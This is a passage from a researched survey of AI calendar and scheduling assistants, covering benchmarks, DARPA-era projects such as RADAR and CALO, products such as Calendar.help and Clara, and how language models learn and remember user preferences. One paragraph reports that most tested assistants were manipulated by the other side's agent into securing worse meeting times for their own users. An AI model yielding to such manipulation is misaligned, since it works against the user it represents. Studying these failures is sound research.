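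Zou and colleagues adapted SD-MAP from an earlier version of Modi and Veloso's work. CalBench treated everyone as equally hard to schedule, so SD-MAP would move an existing meeting only if that meeting had fewer participants than the new one. Every meeting in the test had three participants, so the rule could never apply. SD-MAP's low score therefore isn't evidence against the rule that failed only 2% of the time.

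### Loyal to whom?

CalBench rewards assistants for limiting the burden on the whole group. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (Payne et al., May 2026) instead scores an assistant on what it secures for its own user. The assistant manages one day of its user's calendar and receives a meeting request from another person's assistant. It knows how much its user values each slot, and the other person has the opposite preferences. At least three slots are free for both, but the opening request always clashes with something in the user's calendar.

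The score is the share of the available benefit that the user gets:

score = (value of chosen slot − value of worst slot) / (value of best slot − value of worst slot),

counting only slots that are free for both. If those slots are worth 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 to the user, booking the middle one scores 0.2/0.7, or 0.29.

Payne and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The assistants almost always booked the meeting, but on average they secured less than half of the available benefit for their users. Telling them explicitly to pursue the user's interests raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 and barely changed GPT-4.1's. In one case, GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposal without checking the calendar, although the user already had a meeting at that time.

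A second score measured whether the assistants negotiated competently, for example by checking the calendar and first proposing a time that suited the user. All four models earned at least half marks on both scores in more than half of the calendar tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 90%. Its average on these tasks therefore can't be far below the midpoint, so the poor overall average must come more from other models or from tests with less explicit instructions. When the other side tried to manipulate the assistants, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 regularly refused, and the other three got much worse times for their users.

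The two benchmarks can rank times for the same meeting differently. Ana's assistant earns a loyalty score of 1 for Monday and (9 − 4)/(10 − 4), or 0.83, for Tuesday, although Tuesday is better for the group. An assistant also loses points for giving way to the user's boss, even if the user would have done the same. Microsoft Research acknowledges that pushing too hard with a senior executive can damage a valuable relationship, but its test treats everyone on the other side alike and starts each negotiation with no history.

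The models in both benchmarks date from May 2026 or earlier, and developers have released stronger ones since, so the exact scores are probably out of date. Stronger models should make fewer booking errors, but greater ability doesn't determine whether an assistant should press for Monday or accept Tuesday.

Newer work trains and tests assistants for these negotiations. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (August 2026) trains small language models to negotiate for a user and tests them in six areas, including Microsoft's calendar task. In *MASBench* (October 2026), assistants with private calendars look for a common time by sending messages the whole group can read.

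*Inter-Agent Influence* (November 2026) presents the scenario closest to an ordinary disagreement between colleagues. Two team leads of equal rank each want a meeting slot that would displace something in the other's calendar, and only one slot is acceptable to both. Their assistants must agree within a fixed number of messages. If the leads had to meet every month, they might prefer to take turns getting their first choice, but their assistants would have to remember whose turn it was.

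## Did the assistants save work, and which designs lasted?

None of the main research projects showed that a learning calendar assistant saved its users work over months of ordinary use. The strongest experiment, from Carnegie Mellon's RADAR project, found that people handled a simulated crisis better when their software had learned something beforehand. Among commercial products, simple scheduling polls that learn almost nothing have survived, while Microsoft and the start-up x.ai shut down assistants that could do much more.

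A correct prediction saves work only if using it takes less effort than doing without it. Suppose that typing one detail of a meeting takes 6 seconds, checking a suggestion takes 2, and replacing a wrong one takes another 7. If the assistant is right a share a of the time, each detail takes an average of

2 + 7(1 − a) seconds.

At CAP's accuracy of 47%, each detail takes an average of 5.7 seconds, which saves the user 0.3 seconds. With four details per meeting and 16 meetings a week, CAP saves 19 seconds a week. An assistant that was right 80% of the time would save nearly three minutes a week, and one that was right less than 43% of the time would waste time. If setting up the software took 20 minutes, the 80% assistant would save that much time in about seven weeks. CAP would need more than a year, and its user's timetable would have changed by then.

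Those times are invented, but they show that accuracy does not measure the time users spend reading and correcting suggestions. Spaulding and Weber (2009), in *Usability Engineering Methods for Interactive Intelligent Systems*, advise designers to ask early on whether the burden of correcting mistakes might outweigh the benefit of the help. They also note that people may not want to lose some kinds of work. A manager who compiles a monthly briefing may see that work as part of their value to the organisation, and may resent software that makes it unnecessary.

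### An exam for CALO

The DARPA programme that paid for CALO and RADAR evaluated its systems every year. According to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), CALO spent time with its user and then took an achievement-style test of 153 questions about an administrative assistant's work. Yorke-Smith noted that the project's experiments measured learning in a controlled setting, not in daily use.

This kind of test suits a sponsor who wants to know whether software can learn, but it doesn't measure whether the software helps its users. CALO's score would rise if it learned the name of a colleague's manager and correctly answered a question about it, even if the user already knew the name. Fixing PTIME's awkward screens would have added nothing to a learning score, even if it made PTIME easier to use. Yorke-Smith's first lesson from the project is that evaluators should start from how people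 will use the technology and from the competing interests of everyone involved.

### A conference in crisis

RADAR's tests were closer to real work because people used the software in them. Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues (2006), in *The RADAR Test Methodology*, recruited people from outside the project to fill in for an unavailable conference planner. The imaginary conference lasted four days, had more than 130 talks and posters, and had just lost most of its rooms for a day and a half. Participants had to reschedule events, change orders for catering and equipment, correct the website and write a briefing for the conference chair.

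They worked from 107 emails, 42 of which were irrelevant. The stock of messages included one from a man who wanted all of Wednesday free for his wedding anniversary and another from a niece hoping for cheap theatre tickets. English students wrote the messages and left in natural mistakes.

One group used ordinary tools, including Outlook and an Excel spreadsheet. A second group used RADAR without its learned knowledge, and a third used RADAR with it. Everyone had half an hour of instruction and two hours to work, and could earn up to $20 extra for finishing the main jobs.

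An outside team designed a score from 0 to 1. The schedule counted for two-thirds of it, with penalties for spending money and for asking other people to give up their rooms. The website and the briefing counted for a sixth each. Participants also rated the software from 1 to 7, with 1 the best.

| | Participants | Score | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 29 | 0.507 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
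| RADAR without learning | 34 | 0.534 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| RADAR with learning | 32 | 0.633 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

Learning raised RADAR's average score by 0.099, or about 19%, and a difference that large would almost never arise by chance. This comparison is a good one because the groups with and without learning used much the same software in the same months. The comparison with ordinary tools is weaker because the group using them took the test in autumn 2005, and the RADAR groups took it the following spring. Without learning, RADAR's lead over ordinary tools was only 0.027, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

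RADAR had mostly learned about the world, though, rather than about its user. It had learned the details of rooms, how the people who had reserved them responded to requests, and how to make routine changes to the website. Steinfeld and colleagues counted learning only if it came through normal use, such as when RADAR asked someone how many people a room held and that person looked it up. They did not count copying the specifications of every building into the program. The experiment is therefore good evidence that software can learn useful facts during use, but it provides little evidence about whether software can learn that a particular user hates Monday mornings.

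The participants also didn't have to teach RADAR anything, because junior members of the project had already trained it. The score doesn't subtract the time that took. Because everybody worked for the same two hours, the score measures how much better the result was, not how much time RADAR saved.

The group with learning did worse on one task. Only 28% of them compiled a briefing, compared with 56% of the group without learning. Steinfeld and colleagues think the gap came more from how people divided their time than from a fault in the software. RADAR could point out a task in the inbox, but the user still had to decide whether to do it before something else.

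It is also hard to tell which parts of RADAR helped. The tested version had five learning components, and testing every on-off combination would take 32 groups, or 960 people at 30 per group. Steinfeld and colleagues could only break down the score, and found that most of the gain came from scheduling and from publishing the new schedule on the website. They traced the website gain to a component that learned from examples how to make batches of updates.

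### Did people find them useful?

Participants found the ordinary tools easier to use than either version of RADAR. Those who had RADAR with learning scored 25% higher than those with ordinary tools, but rated their software slightly less useful. The difference in ratings was small enough to be chance, so people probably didn't notice the benefit. They couldn't know how they would have done with the other software.

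In 2011, PTIME's developers reported an evaluation of how useful people thought it was. Perceived usefulness is worth measuring, since people won't keep using a tool they consider useless, but RADAR's results suggest that it's a poor substitute for measuring the work itself. People can also be satisfied for reasons unrelated to learning, as PTIME's users seem to have been.

### Why was a fair test so hard?

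PTIME needed months of use to learn from, but people would use it for that long only if it already worked well. *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems* (2016), the developers' longer retrospective on the project, discusses this problem. According to Yorke-Smith, it wasn't obvious at the start how robust and usable the software would have to be before anyone could evaluate it properly. Most of the developers had trained as technologists and knew how to run laboratory experiments.

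A trial in real use costs more than a laboratory trial because the software has to be much more reliable. If a program crashes while sending invitations, a researcher in a laboratory can restart it, but in an office five people may turn up at the wrong time. Yorke-Smith concludes that real-use trials need significant extra development and that their success depends on how easily people can adopt the system. If forty people join a trial and thirty leave in the second week because the program is slow, the remaining ten provide little evidence of what the program would have learned by the sixth month.

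Spaulding and Weber similarly criticize projects that wait until the end to test their software on users. Ordinary design faults can then hide how well the AI works, and the team has no time left to fix them. They advise also testing the AI separately, so that designers know its limits before they build the screens around it.

Researchers can avoid the wait by using synthetic users, the simulated people in many of the earlier experiments, but these are much easier to learn from than real users. Suppose a program is trying to learn whether a user prefers mornings. If a synthetic user always picks the morning, five choices are enough to show the preference clearly, because someone with no preference would pick five mornings in a row only 3% of the time. A real user who prefers mornings may choose them only 70% of the time, because the room, the other participants and the rest of the day matter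 too. The program would then need about 37 choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference by a similar standard.

Tests with synthetic users can also make learning look too easy when researchers give those users the same kind of preferences that the program assumes. If both use a weighted sum, the program only has to find the weights. A real person's preferences may not fit a weighted sum, and PTIME's developers could show its learning converging only with simulated feedback. Synthetic users can't show that anybody saved time, but they are still good for comparing methods and rejecting bad ones, because a program that can't learn from a perfectly consistent user is unlikely to learn from a real one.

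A fair test would need real people using a working assistant on their own calendars, long enough for the software to learn their habits and adapt when those habits changed. RADAR's three groups are a good model. Researchers would randomly assign people to use the assistant with learning, the same assistant without learning, or their usual tools. They would count the time people spent setting up, checking and correcting the software, as well as the time invitees spent answering it. They would record serious mistakes, such as cancelling a meeting with the director, separately because a good average can hide them.

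Such a test would also have to be fairly large. Suppose people spend an average of 60 minutes a week on scheduling, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. The test would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-minute saving. Measuring everyone's scheduling time before the trial would reduce this number, but PTIME's 2005 trial, which had fifteen people and lasted a week, could not have detected a saving of that size.

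### People behind the assistant

Microsoft's Calendar.help was in real use for months, but it had no comparison group. *Calendar.help* (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017) describes an assistant called Cal that people could copy into an email, as they might copy a secretary. Cal checked the user's calendar, emailed possible times to the invitees, sent reminders and added the agreed meeting to the calendar. Users gave a few default preferences when they signed up, such as their usual meeting length.

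Software handled the parts of scheduling that it could do reliably. It passed the rest to human workers as small, clearly defined tasks, such as finding the location in an email. If a worker got stuck, an expert took over the whole request. The versions Cranshaw and colleagues tested had little automation, and the same hired workers did both the small tasks and the expert ones. The trials are therefore better evidence about delegating the scheduling of meetings than about artificial intelligence.

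Between April and August 2016, 178 employees of a large technology company delegated 1,894 meetings to Cal without being paid to take part. Cal scheduled 1,626 of them, or 86%. The organisers cancelled the rest, often because the request was only a test or a job candidate wasn't interested.

Experts had to step in on 61% of requests. Those requests took an average of 19.3 minutes of human work and the others took 2.6, for an overall average of about 13 minutes. One user estimated that Cal saved three to five minutes per meeting. If that's typical, Microsoft's workers spent roughly three minutes for every minute they saved the organiser. Cal could still be worthwhile for someone whose time is valuable or who hates chasing replies, but it moved the work to other people and probably increased the total.

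Better knowledge of the user's preferences would not have helped with most of the hard cases. The most common reasons for calling an expert were unexpected or repeated emails from an invitee (32%), no proposed time that suited everybody (27%) and no reply (26%). These categories overlap, but all three come from dealing with other people.

Understanding email was another obstacle. Cranshaw and colleagues used the workers' answers to train a program to interpret invitees' replies. It identified exactly the right set of acceptable times in 73% of replies, compared with 11% for always giving the most common answer. A simpler set of rules found the requested meeting time in only 39% of emails, so the researchers planned to show its guesses to workers as suggestions.

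Calendar.help suited a few people very well. Its ten busiest users arranged 1,016 meetings, more than half the total, and one of them arranged 180 in about thirteen weeks. But 47% of users made only one request. Recruiters were common among the participants, and 84% of requests were for meetings between two people. A recruiter who arranges ten interviews a week with strangers has much more to delegate than someone whose colleagues all use the same calendar system.

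Some users enjoyed having what looked like a personal assistant, while one called Cal a "colleague" because he didn't want to seem more important than his contacts. Users generally avoided using Cal with anyone senior to them. Invitees still had to compare the proposed times with their own calendars. One job candidate complained that Cal was pushy, and the recruiter had to apologise.

### Schedulers for sale

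Microsoft also bought Genee, a start-up in this field. Clancy (2016) reported in *Microsoft Bought This Startup to Make Scheduling Meetings Simpler* that Genee could recognise an emailed request for a meeting and look for times that suited everyone's calendar.

Calendar.help became Scheduler, which Microsoft launched in June 2021 and retired in September 2023. Scheduler worked through Cortana, Microsoft's digital assistant, and still sent difficult requests to human staff. Practical 365's *Delegate Meeting Coordination to Cortana* gives the price as $10 a month for each user, plus a licence for the mailbox that received the requests.

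Microsoft gave no reason for closing Scheduler. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Close Cortana Scheduler Service* (2022) suggests that too few customers bought it at that price, and that organisations struggled to work out which employees needed it. Petri's *Microsoft to Retire Meeting Scheduler Service in 2023* also reports complaints about the price. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is supported by sales figures.

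The start-up x.ai offered scheduling assistants named Amy and Andrew Ingram, which at first worked entirely by email. Bizzabo, an event-management company, bought x.ai in May 2021 and closed its separate scheduling service that October, according to Bizzabo's *Scheduling Tool Will Be Sunset* (2021). The founder described the business as healthy, and Bizzabo wanted to use the technology in its own product. FirstMark's *Congratulations x.ai! Acquired by Bizzabo* (2021) reproduces an announcement in which x.ai reported adding 363% more users in 2020. Sellers have an obvious reason to describe their business favorably, but given this evidence, the closure doesn't prove that customers had rejected the assistant.

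Clara, another email assistant, has lasted. UC Today's *Decoding Clara* (2018) describes how it passed questions its software couldn't answer to remote human workers. Clara Labs now advertises a fully automated service in which no human reads the user's email, and charges $80 a month for 30 meetings. The company says it has scheduled more than a million meetings over more than ten years. About 280 customers, each scheduling 30 meetings a month, would account for an average of roughly 100,000 meetings a year, so Clara may have survived by serving a fairly small group of people who schedule many meetings.

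### Was it simplicity, price or trust?

Clara survived even though Scheduler looked like better value, so price alone doesn't explain which services lasted. If an assistant saves four minutes per meeting, Clara's 30 meetings save two hours, and the subscription pays for itself if the user's time is worth more than $40 an hour. The average Calendar.help user arranged about nine meetings a month. For that many meetings at Scheduler's price, the break-even point is a little over $16 an hour, before the cost of the mailbox.

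The cost of human help may have mattered more than the price to customers. Calendar.help's workers spent about 13 minutes on each request. At $15 an hour, the lowest rate Microsoft paid in its first study, nine requests a month would cost $29 in wages, nearly three times what Scheduler later charged. Scheduler may not have lost money, since Microsoft had probably automated more of the work by 2021. But with labor costs like these, a service like this needed either much better software or customers who would pay a lot.

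There is little evidence about whether people trusted these assistants. Calendar.help's participants never raised a concern about privacy, but they were volunteers using their own employer's experimental service. Practical 365 considered it a problem that Microsoft's staff could read the email conversation when a request was difficult, even if the conversation was confidential. Clara's current advertising suggests the company expects customers to care about this, but none of these sources shows how many people refused an email assistant for this reason.

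Booking links and polls, which need no assistant, probably lasted because they are simple. A booking link shows someone's free times, and the visitor picks one. A poll asks several people to mark the times they can make. Neither tool has to interpret an email or predict what anybody wants, so there is little to check and no expert to pay. Both let people who know their own week choose the time, but they also give invitees work that a secretary might have done for them. Cranshaw and colleagues thought shared polls might work better than Cal for large meetings, because people sometimes become more flexible when they can see what suits the others.

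Doodle, one of the best-known polling services, was still in business in November 2026. Clockwise, a more ambitious product that rearranged calendars automatically, had closed that March. *Clockwise is shutting down* (Schellenberg, 2026) recommends simpler methods as more reliable, but Schellenberg wrote it for Doodle, which had its own product to sell. We also can't tell from a company's survival how many people use its product, or whether they would prefer a good assistant if they had one.

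A scheduling poll can adapt to people's responses without learning a user's habits over months. *Togedule* (2025) uses a language model to help arrange group meetings. As people respond, it adjusts the choices it shows to the remaining attendees, then recommends times to the organiser, who makes the final choice. Organisers who used it tended to make better decisions in less time.

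## Do language models learn scheduling preferences better?

Language models understand requests and stated preferences much better than older assistants, but they aren't clearly better at learning preferences from experience. In a detailed calendar test, models from 2025 made nearly as many mistakes at the end of a simulated year as at the start, except for one that researchers trained to keep notes. Newer models still carry out tasks much more reliably than they choose what a particular user would want. The best evidence from real people concerns research reports and chatbots, so it applies to calendars only indirectly.

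### What researchers no longer have to build

CAP's developers had to choose about a dozen attributes for predicting each detail of a meeting, and CAP had no information about meetings until a user entered some. A language model can read an email that says Thursday no longer works because a flight lands late, and work out which meeting has to move and whether to make it earlier or later. It also starts with general information about offices, for example that a thesis defence is harder to move than a coffee. NESA needed half a million calendar events to learn similar things.

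*ScheduleMe* (Wijerathne, Nimasha and colleagues, 2025) built a calendar assistant from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, without training it on scheduling. One agent talks to the user and passes jobs to others that check, add, change or delete events in Google Calendar. The assistant handled all 20 English test requests correctly, and between 13 and 18 out of 20 in each of five other languages. In a separate study, 20 people reported completing 92% of their tasks. Calendar.help's simple rules did far worse, but they were tested on real emails, while ScheduleMe's developers wrote their own test requests.

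ScheduleMe doesn't learn preferences, however. A user who turns down ten Friday afternoons may well get an eleventh.

Language models also make it easier to state a preference. SRI's interviewees avoided late meetings on days when they shared a car, but none of PTIME's seven criteria covered cars. A user can tell a language model that preference, and the reason for it, in one sentence. The model may then infer that the preference doesn't apply when the other driver is on holiday, whereas a rule about late meetings would still apply.

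### A simulated year of clashes

It is easier to understand a preference the user states than to infer one from what the user does. *PEARL*, a January 2026 paper from the University of Illinois and two companies, tests inference with a benchmark called CalConflictBench. The benchmark has ten synthetic users in two invented organisations, and each user faces 104 clashes over a year, each between five overlapping events. The model must accept one event and rank all five, and it then learns which one the user would have accepted. It can see the organisation chart, the details of the events and up to 20 of the user's past decisions.

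In one example, a PhD student called James Carter has a planning meeting, an equipment calibration, a session on improving some code, a reading group and a workshop on writing a résumé, all at about half past two. The right answer is the calibration, because missing it could spoil his experiments. Each answer is based on a set of priorities for the user's role, such as meeting deadlines or managing people, which the model is not given. The researchers based these priorities on interviews and real calendars, and had three people check each clash.

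Random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time. GPT-5 was wrong 35% of the time, matching the best of the other models. When GPT-5 chose wrongly, it ranked the right event about third on average, so in many of these cases the right event was not its second choice either.

GPT-5 also improved little with experience. It made about 9% fewer mistakes in the last quarter of the year than in the first, which is like going from 37 mistakes per hundred decisions to 34. Some models got slightly worse.

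Showing a model more of the user's history, from 1 past decision up to 20, didn't reliably help either. But this test used Qwen3-8B, a small model, so it is weak evidence of what GPT-5 could do with a longer record. The limit of 20 also partly explains the flat result, because without notes a model has no more evidence about the user at decision 100 than at decision 21. CAP, by contrast, learned from the latest 180 meetings.

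Still, 20 decisions should have been enough to learn something. Each one shows that the user prefers one event to four others, which makes 80 comparisons. The program in *Calendar Assistants that Learn Preferences* needed only 10 to 15, but its task was much easier because it was given a few relevant features as numbers. A language model has to find the relevant features in the text and then work out how much each one matters to this user. The results suggest that it is much better at the first step than the second, but the researchers didn't test an older learning method on the same clashes, which would have helped to distinguish problems with one step from problems with the other.

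### Training a model to keep notes

PEARL is also the name of the researchers' training method, which gives a model a written store called the Strategy Hub. The store is empty at the start of the year and holds up to ten notes of 350 characters each. Before each decision, the model can read or rewrite its notes. For Carter, a note might say that urgent laboratory work comes before coordination meetings and that reading groups can move. The model's history holds only 20 decisions, so notes like this preserve what it learned from decisions that have dropped out.

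Access to the store did little by itself. It reduced the mistakes of Qwen3-4B, a very small model, from 45% to 41%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the higher-scoring ones. PEARL gives a score for every decision:

reward = aF + bD + ½(t/N)R + ½(1 − t/N)U.

F is 1 if the answer is in a valid format, D is 1 if the model accepted the right event, and U is 1 if it used its notes. R is 1 if the model ranked the right event first, and falls by a quarter for each place lower. The weights a and b are fixed, t is the number of the current decision, and N is the total number of decisions.

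The last two weights change over the course of each 20-decision training run. At the second decision, using the notes is worth 0.45 and a perfect ranking 0.05. By the eighteenth, these values have swapped. This gives the model an incentive to record the user's priorities early and apply them later. PEARL also compares each attempt with other attempts at the same point in the run, so training doesn't penalise early decisions just because the model still knows little about the user.

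| | Wrong decisions | Change in mistakes, first quarter to last |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 3% more |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 9% fewer |
| GPT-5 | 35% | 9% fewer |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 35% | 16% fewer |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 3% more |
| Qwen3-4B with notes, no training | 41% | 5% fewer |
| Qwen3-4B trained on correct answers | 27% | 33% fewer |
| Qwen3-4B trained with PEARL | 12% | 76% fewer |

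PEARL cut the small model's mistakes from about 47 in 104 decisions to about 12, far fewer than GPT-5 made. If the small model improved steadily during the year with PEARL, its error rate fell from about 19% in the first quarter to less than 5% in the last.

Some of this skill may have come from training on similar users. The researchers pooled the calendars of 40 synthetic users and divided them at random into training and validation sets. A random split can put different weeks of the same person's year in both sets. Even if this one didn't, the model could have learned what a typical PhD student or executive in these organisations puts first. That would help from the first decision, so it can't fully explain the improvement during the year, but it could make improving much easier. If users come in only a few types, the model may need only a handful of clashes to recognise a user's type,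 but a real person's priorities may not match any of those types.

The reward for using the notes also doesn't depend on whether they are true. An accurate note raises the reward only if it leads to better decisions later. PEARL's low error rate therefore doesn't guarantee that users would recognise their own priorities in its notes.

### One right answer to every clash

CalConflictBench tests whether a model can infer fixed priorities from complete feedback, which is easier than learning from a real user. The priorities stay the same all year, so the model never has to unlearn them. The simulated user also gives the right answer after every decision, whereas a real user may move a meeting back without explaining why and may not notice some mistakes.

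Every clash also has exactly one right answer, so the test leaves out the equally good options that made CAP's scores hard to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that real choices depend on things like tiredness and stress, which a calendar doesn't show. Some clashes are odd in other ways. For example, all five of Carter's events take place in the same conference room, including the calibration of the imaging equipment, so in a real office the room booking would have settled the clash.

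General knowledge can also lead a model to the wrong answer for a particular person. In one case, the user had to choose between a doctor's appointment and a meeting about a moderately serious technical incident. GPT-5 chose the doctor and Qwen3-32B chose the meeting. The researchers count Qwen3-32B's choice as an error, and most people would probably agree. But an engineer who is on call that day and only has a routine check-up might reasonably choose the meeting. Until a model has learned something about the user, it can only go by what most people would want.

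GPT-5's 65% accuracy in this test can't be compared directly with CAP's 47%. CAP had to predict what a real professor would enter, including any compromises, while GPT-5 chose from five options, with the correct answer determined by a fixed set of priorities. A fair comparison would test both on the same real calendar, as Blum did with CAP and Winnow.

### What newer models do with a user's past

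Developers have since replaced GPT-5 and the other models in that test. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The phone's imaginary owner had a history of 3,051 activities, and each of the 130 tasks left out information the model needed. For example, the owner might ask for a table at "my usual restaurant" tomorrow. The model can find the restaurant in the history but has to ask for the time and the number of guests.

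Claude Opus 5 did best. It carried out 91.6% of the required actions but got only 69.4% of the personal choices right. That figure was 76.3% when the answer was in the history and 51.3% when only the user knew it. The model completed 47.7% of tasks with no mistakes. If a task involves three personal choices and a model gets each one right 69% of the time, it will get all three right only about a third of the time, unless its mistakes tend to fall in the same tasks.

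More history helped only up to a point. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, correctly made 35% of the choices that depended on the history when it had no history, and 63% when it saw the 50 most relevant events. The full history brought no further improvement and made the model less likely to ask about things the history didn't contain. The model asked for 34% of the details that only the user could supply when it had no history, but only 21% with the full history. A long record may give a model more material for bad guesses. In one task, an agent booking a trip left the app's pre-filled dates unchanged.

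When Ning and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 look for missing details and ask about them before starting, the share of tasks it completed without mistakes rose from 39% to 54%. But more than half of the details it asked for were unnecessary.

Ten of the tasks involved preference drift, such as an owner who had usually chosen window seats but had recently switched to aisle seats. The models got personal choices right less often on these tasks than on the test as a whole, although ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate. CAP and Winnow had fixed rules for how far back to look, but a language model given the whole history has to infer whether a few aisle seats are a new habit or an exception.

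*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied drift over a longer period in how users want an assistant to behave, such as whether it should send reminders without being asked. Four simulated users, based on characters from television comedies, dealt with an assistant in 99 sessions over an imaginary four months. The users showed their preferences through their reactions to the assistant's actions, and each user changed five preferences during that time.

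Li and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four kinds of memory. Choosing at random would have been right 45% of the time.

| | Right choices | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 11.2% |
| Three systems that search past sessions | about 50% | 11% to 15% |
| A readable file of notes | 59.2% | 25.4% |
| The preference stated outright | about 99% | 98.3% |

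The models nearly always chose correctly when they were told plainly what the user wanted, so the hard part was learning the user's preferences. General ability didn't help much with this. With the file of notes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 58% of the time, and the four models scored within about five percentage points of one another.

The search systems did poorly because they looked for text that resembled the user's latest message, which usually brought up earlier tasks but not the user's complaints about how the assistant had handled them. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant. All four kinds of memory contained the objection, but only the file supplied it to the model. With the other three, the model concluded that the user wanted plenty of reminders.

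The file contained a relevant preference in only 54% of sampled cases. Even so, the models would have been right about 76% of the time, instead of 59%, if they had used those notes as well as they used a plain statement and had otherwise done as well as they did without memory. Some notes were probably vague or out of date. Others applied only at work or only at home, but the models used them in both places. When a user's preferences differed between work and home, the models got both right in 14% of cases with the file and 22% without any memory.

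*AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real conversations, also found that models had difficulty with implied information and preference drift. These results are consistent with CalConflictBench, although none of the three tests has a model manage a calendar for a year.

### What real people's choices show

*DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), the most informative study of real people, followed 19 computer scientists for five weeks as they used an AI system that writes research reports. The system suggested changes, such as adding a section on datasets, and the participants accepted or rejected them, making 8,103 choices in total. GPT-5 then predicted some of these choices from different kinds of information about the user. The scores below are out of 100 and give equal weight to accepted and rejected suggestions.

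| Information given to GPT-5 | Score |
|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 50 |
| Five rules written by the user | 60 |
| Past choices of all the users | 61 |
| Five rules that GPT-5 inferred from the user's choices | 63 |
| The user's own past choices | 68 |

The differences among the middle three could be due to chance, but the user's own choices were clearly more useful than the rules the user wrote. PTIME's developers had also found only a weak match between people's stated and true preferences. Written notes of five short rules are easy for a user to check, but the scores suggest they leave out some of what the original choices reveal.

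Balepur and colleagues also measured how predictable the users were. Five months later, 18 of them reconsidered the suggestions for four of their earlier questions. Their new choices predicted their old ones with a score of 67, and GPT-5 scored 66 on the same questions. On average, GPT-5 predicted people's choices about as well as their own later choices did. CAP's records couldn't show how much any inconsistency in the professors' choices limited prediction, because nobody asked them to schedule the same meeting twice.

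Users varied widely around the average, with consistency scores ranging from 43 to 95, and GPT-5 did much worse than it could have on some of the consistent ones. An assistant still has a lot to learn about those users, but it would do better to offer less consistent users a choice each time. Users sometimes had good reasons for changing their preferences. One first wanted a report to begin with definitions because they suited its audience, but later rejected them, already knowing the subject. Similarly, someone who likes short meetings might set aside two hours for a new colleague.

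In a final test, users accepted 86% of suggestions based on their past choices, 82% of suggestions that used no personal information, and 74% of suggestions based on their written rules. Learning from past choices helped, but only slightly, because good generic suggestions already suited most people.

Personal information can also make an answer worse. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used 550 real conversations from 50 users to test how well models infer facts about each user, choose the relevant ones and write personalised replies. Three paid annotators rated 54.6% of these replies no better than ordinary ones, though the users themselves might have felt differently. In over half of the doubtful inferences, the model had generalised too far, such as concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. The models also treated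 40% to 60% of the facts as relevant to a new request, while people chose about 20%. A scheduling assistant that made the same mistakes might start offering everyone 7 a.m. meetings after seeing one early meeting with a colleague in Tokyo.

### Can users correct what an assistant has learned?

People could read CAP's rules, and SmartCal let users edit the patterns it found. Written notes are even easier to understand because they can include reasons and exceptions in ordinary language.

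*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into an assistant that arranges speakers for a university seminar. The assistant keeps a list of written policies, such as giving up on a speaker after three unanswered emails, and highlights the one behind each step it proposes. If a speaker asks to appear by video and no policy covers this, the assistant asks the organiser and adds the answer to the list. The organiser can edit any policy. Ten people tried the assistant with simulated speakers over two days and became more comfortable handing over tasks. The visible policies may have helped, but people also tend to grow more comfortable with software as they get used to it. The researchers also used the assistant in three real deployments.

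Consumer chatbots usually save memories about users without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about people who donated their records, and found no explicit user request for 96% of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found a similar share, over 95%, among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both studies looked for requests by searching for words such as "remember", so they probably missed some, but not enough to change the conclusion.

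Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the memories came directly from what the user had told ChatGPT, but a memory that starts out true can become misleading. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT had recorded temporary health complaints as lasting traits. A calendar assistant could similarly turn "leaving early this week for physiotherapy" into "avoids afternoon meetings" and keep that memory long after the treatment ended.

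Users can review, change and delete ChatGPT's memories. In Dash and colleagues' study, the 65 people with any memories had about 32 each, few enough to read in several minutes. But many people may never read them. People interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) complained of inaccurate memories and crude tools for managing them, and some didn't know the tools existed. Interviewees also wanted to choose which memories applied to which tasks. That would help with the mix-ups between work and home that Li and colleagues found.

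Correcting a note is only useful if the assistant follows it. CAP's rules produced its suggestions directly, so if someone had changed a rule from 30 minutes to 45, every suggestion from that rule would have changed too. A language model processes a note along with the rest of its input and may not follow it. In one test in *Leto* (2026), a user states a preference early in a long conversation. With the whole conversation available, GPT-4o mini followed the preference only 3.3% of the time. When a memory system had found the preference and supplied it, the model followed it 32% to 64% of the time, depending on the system.

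That model is old and small. The newer ones in Li and colleagues' study nearly always picked the right setting once they knew the preference, but they didn't always follow it. For five of the settings, such as giving short answers or hiding the reasoning, models that chose correctly behaved suitably only 60% of the time, compared with 95% for the other 25. For example, one model chose to hide its reasoning but then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons.

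A model may also have an accurate note and still apply it to the wrong situation. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a user who likes jasmine tea and later buys some as a birthday present for a sister. The stored memories correctly recorded the tea as a gift, but the researchers found that a clear record doesn't guarantee that a model will use it properly. Similarly, an assistant could record that a user accepted an eight o'clock meeting as a favor to a colleague and still treat the meeting as evidence that the user likes early meetings.

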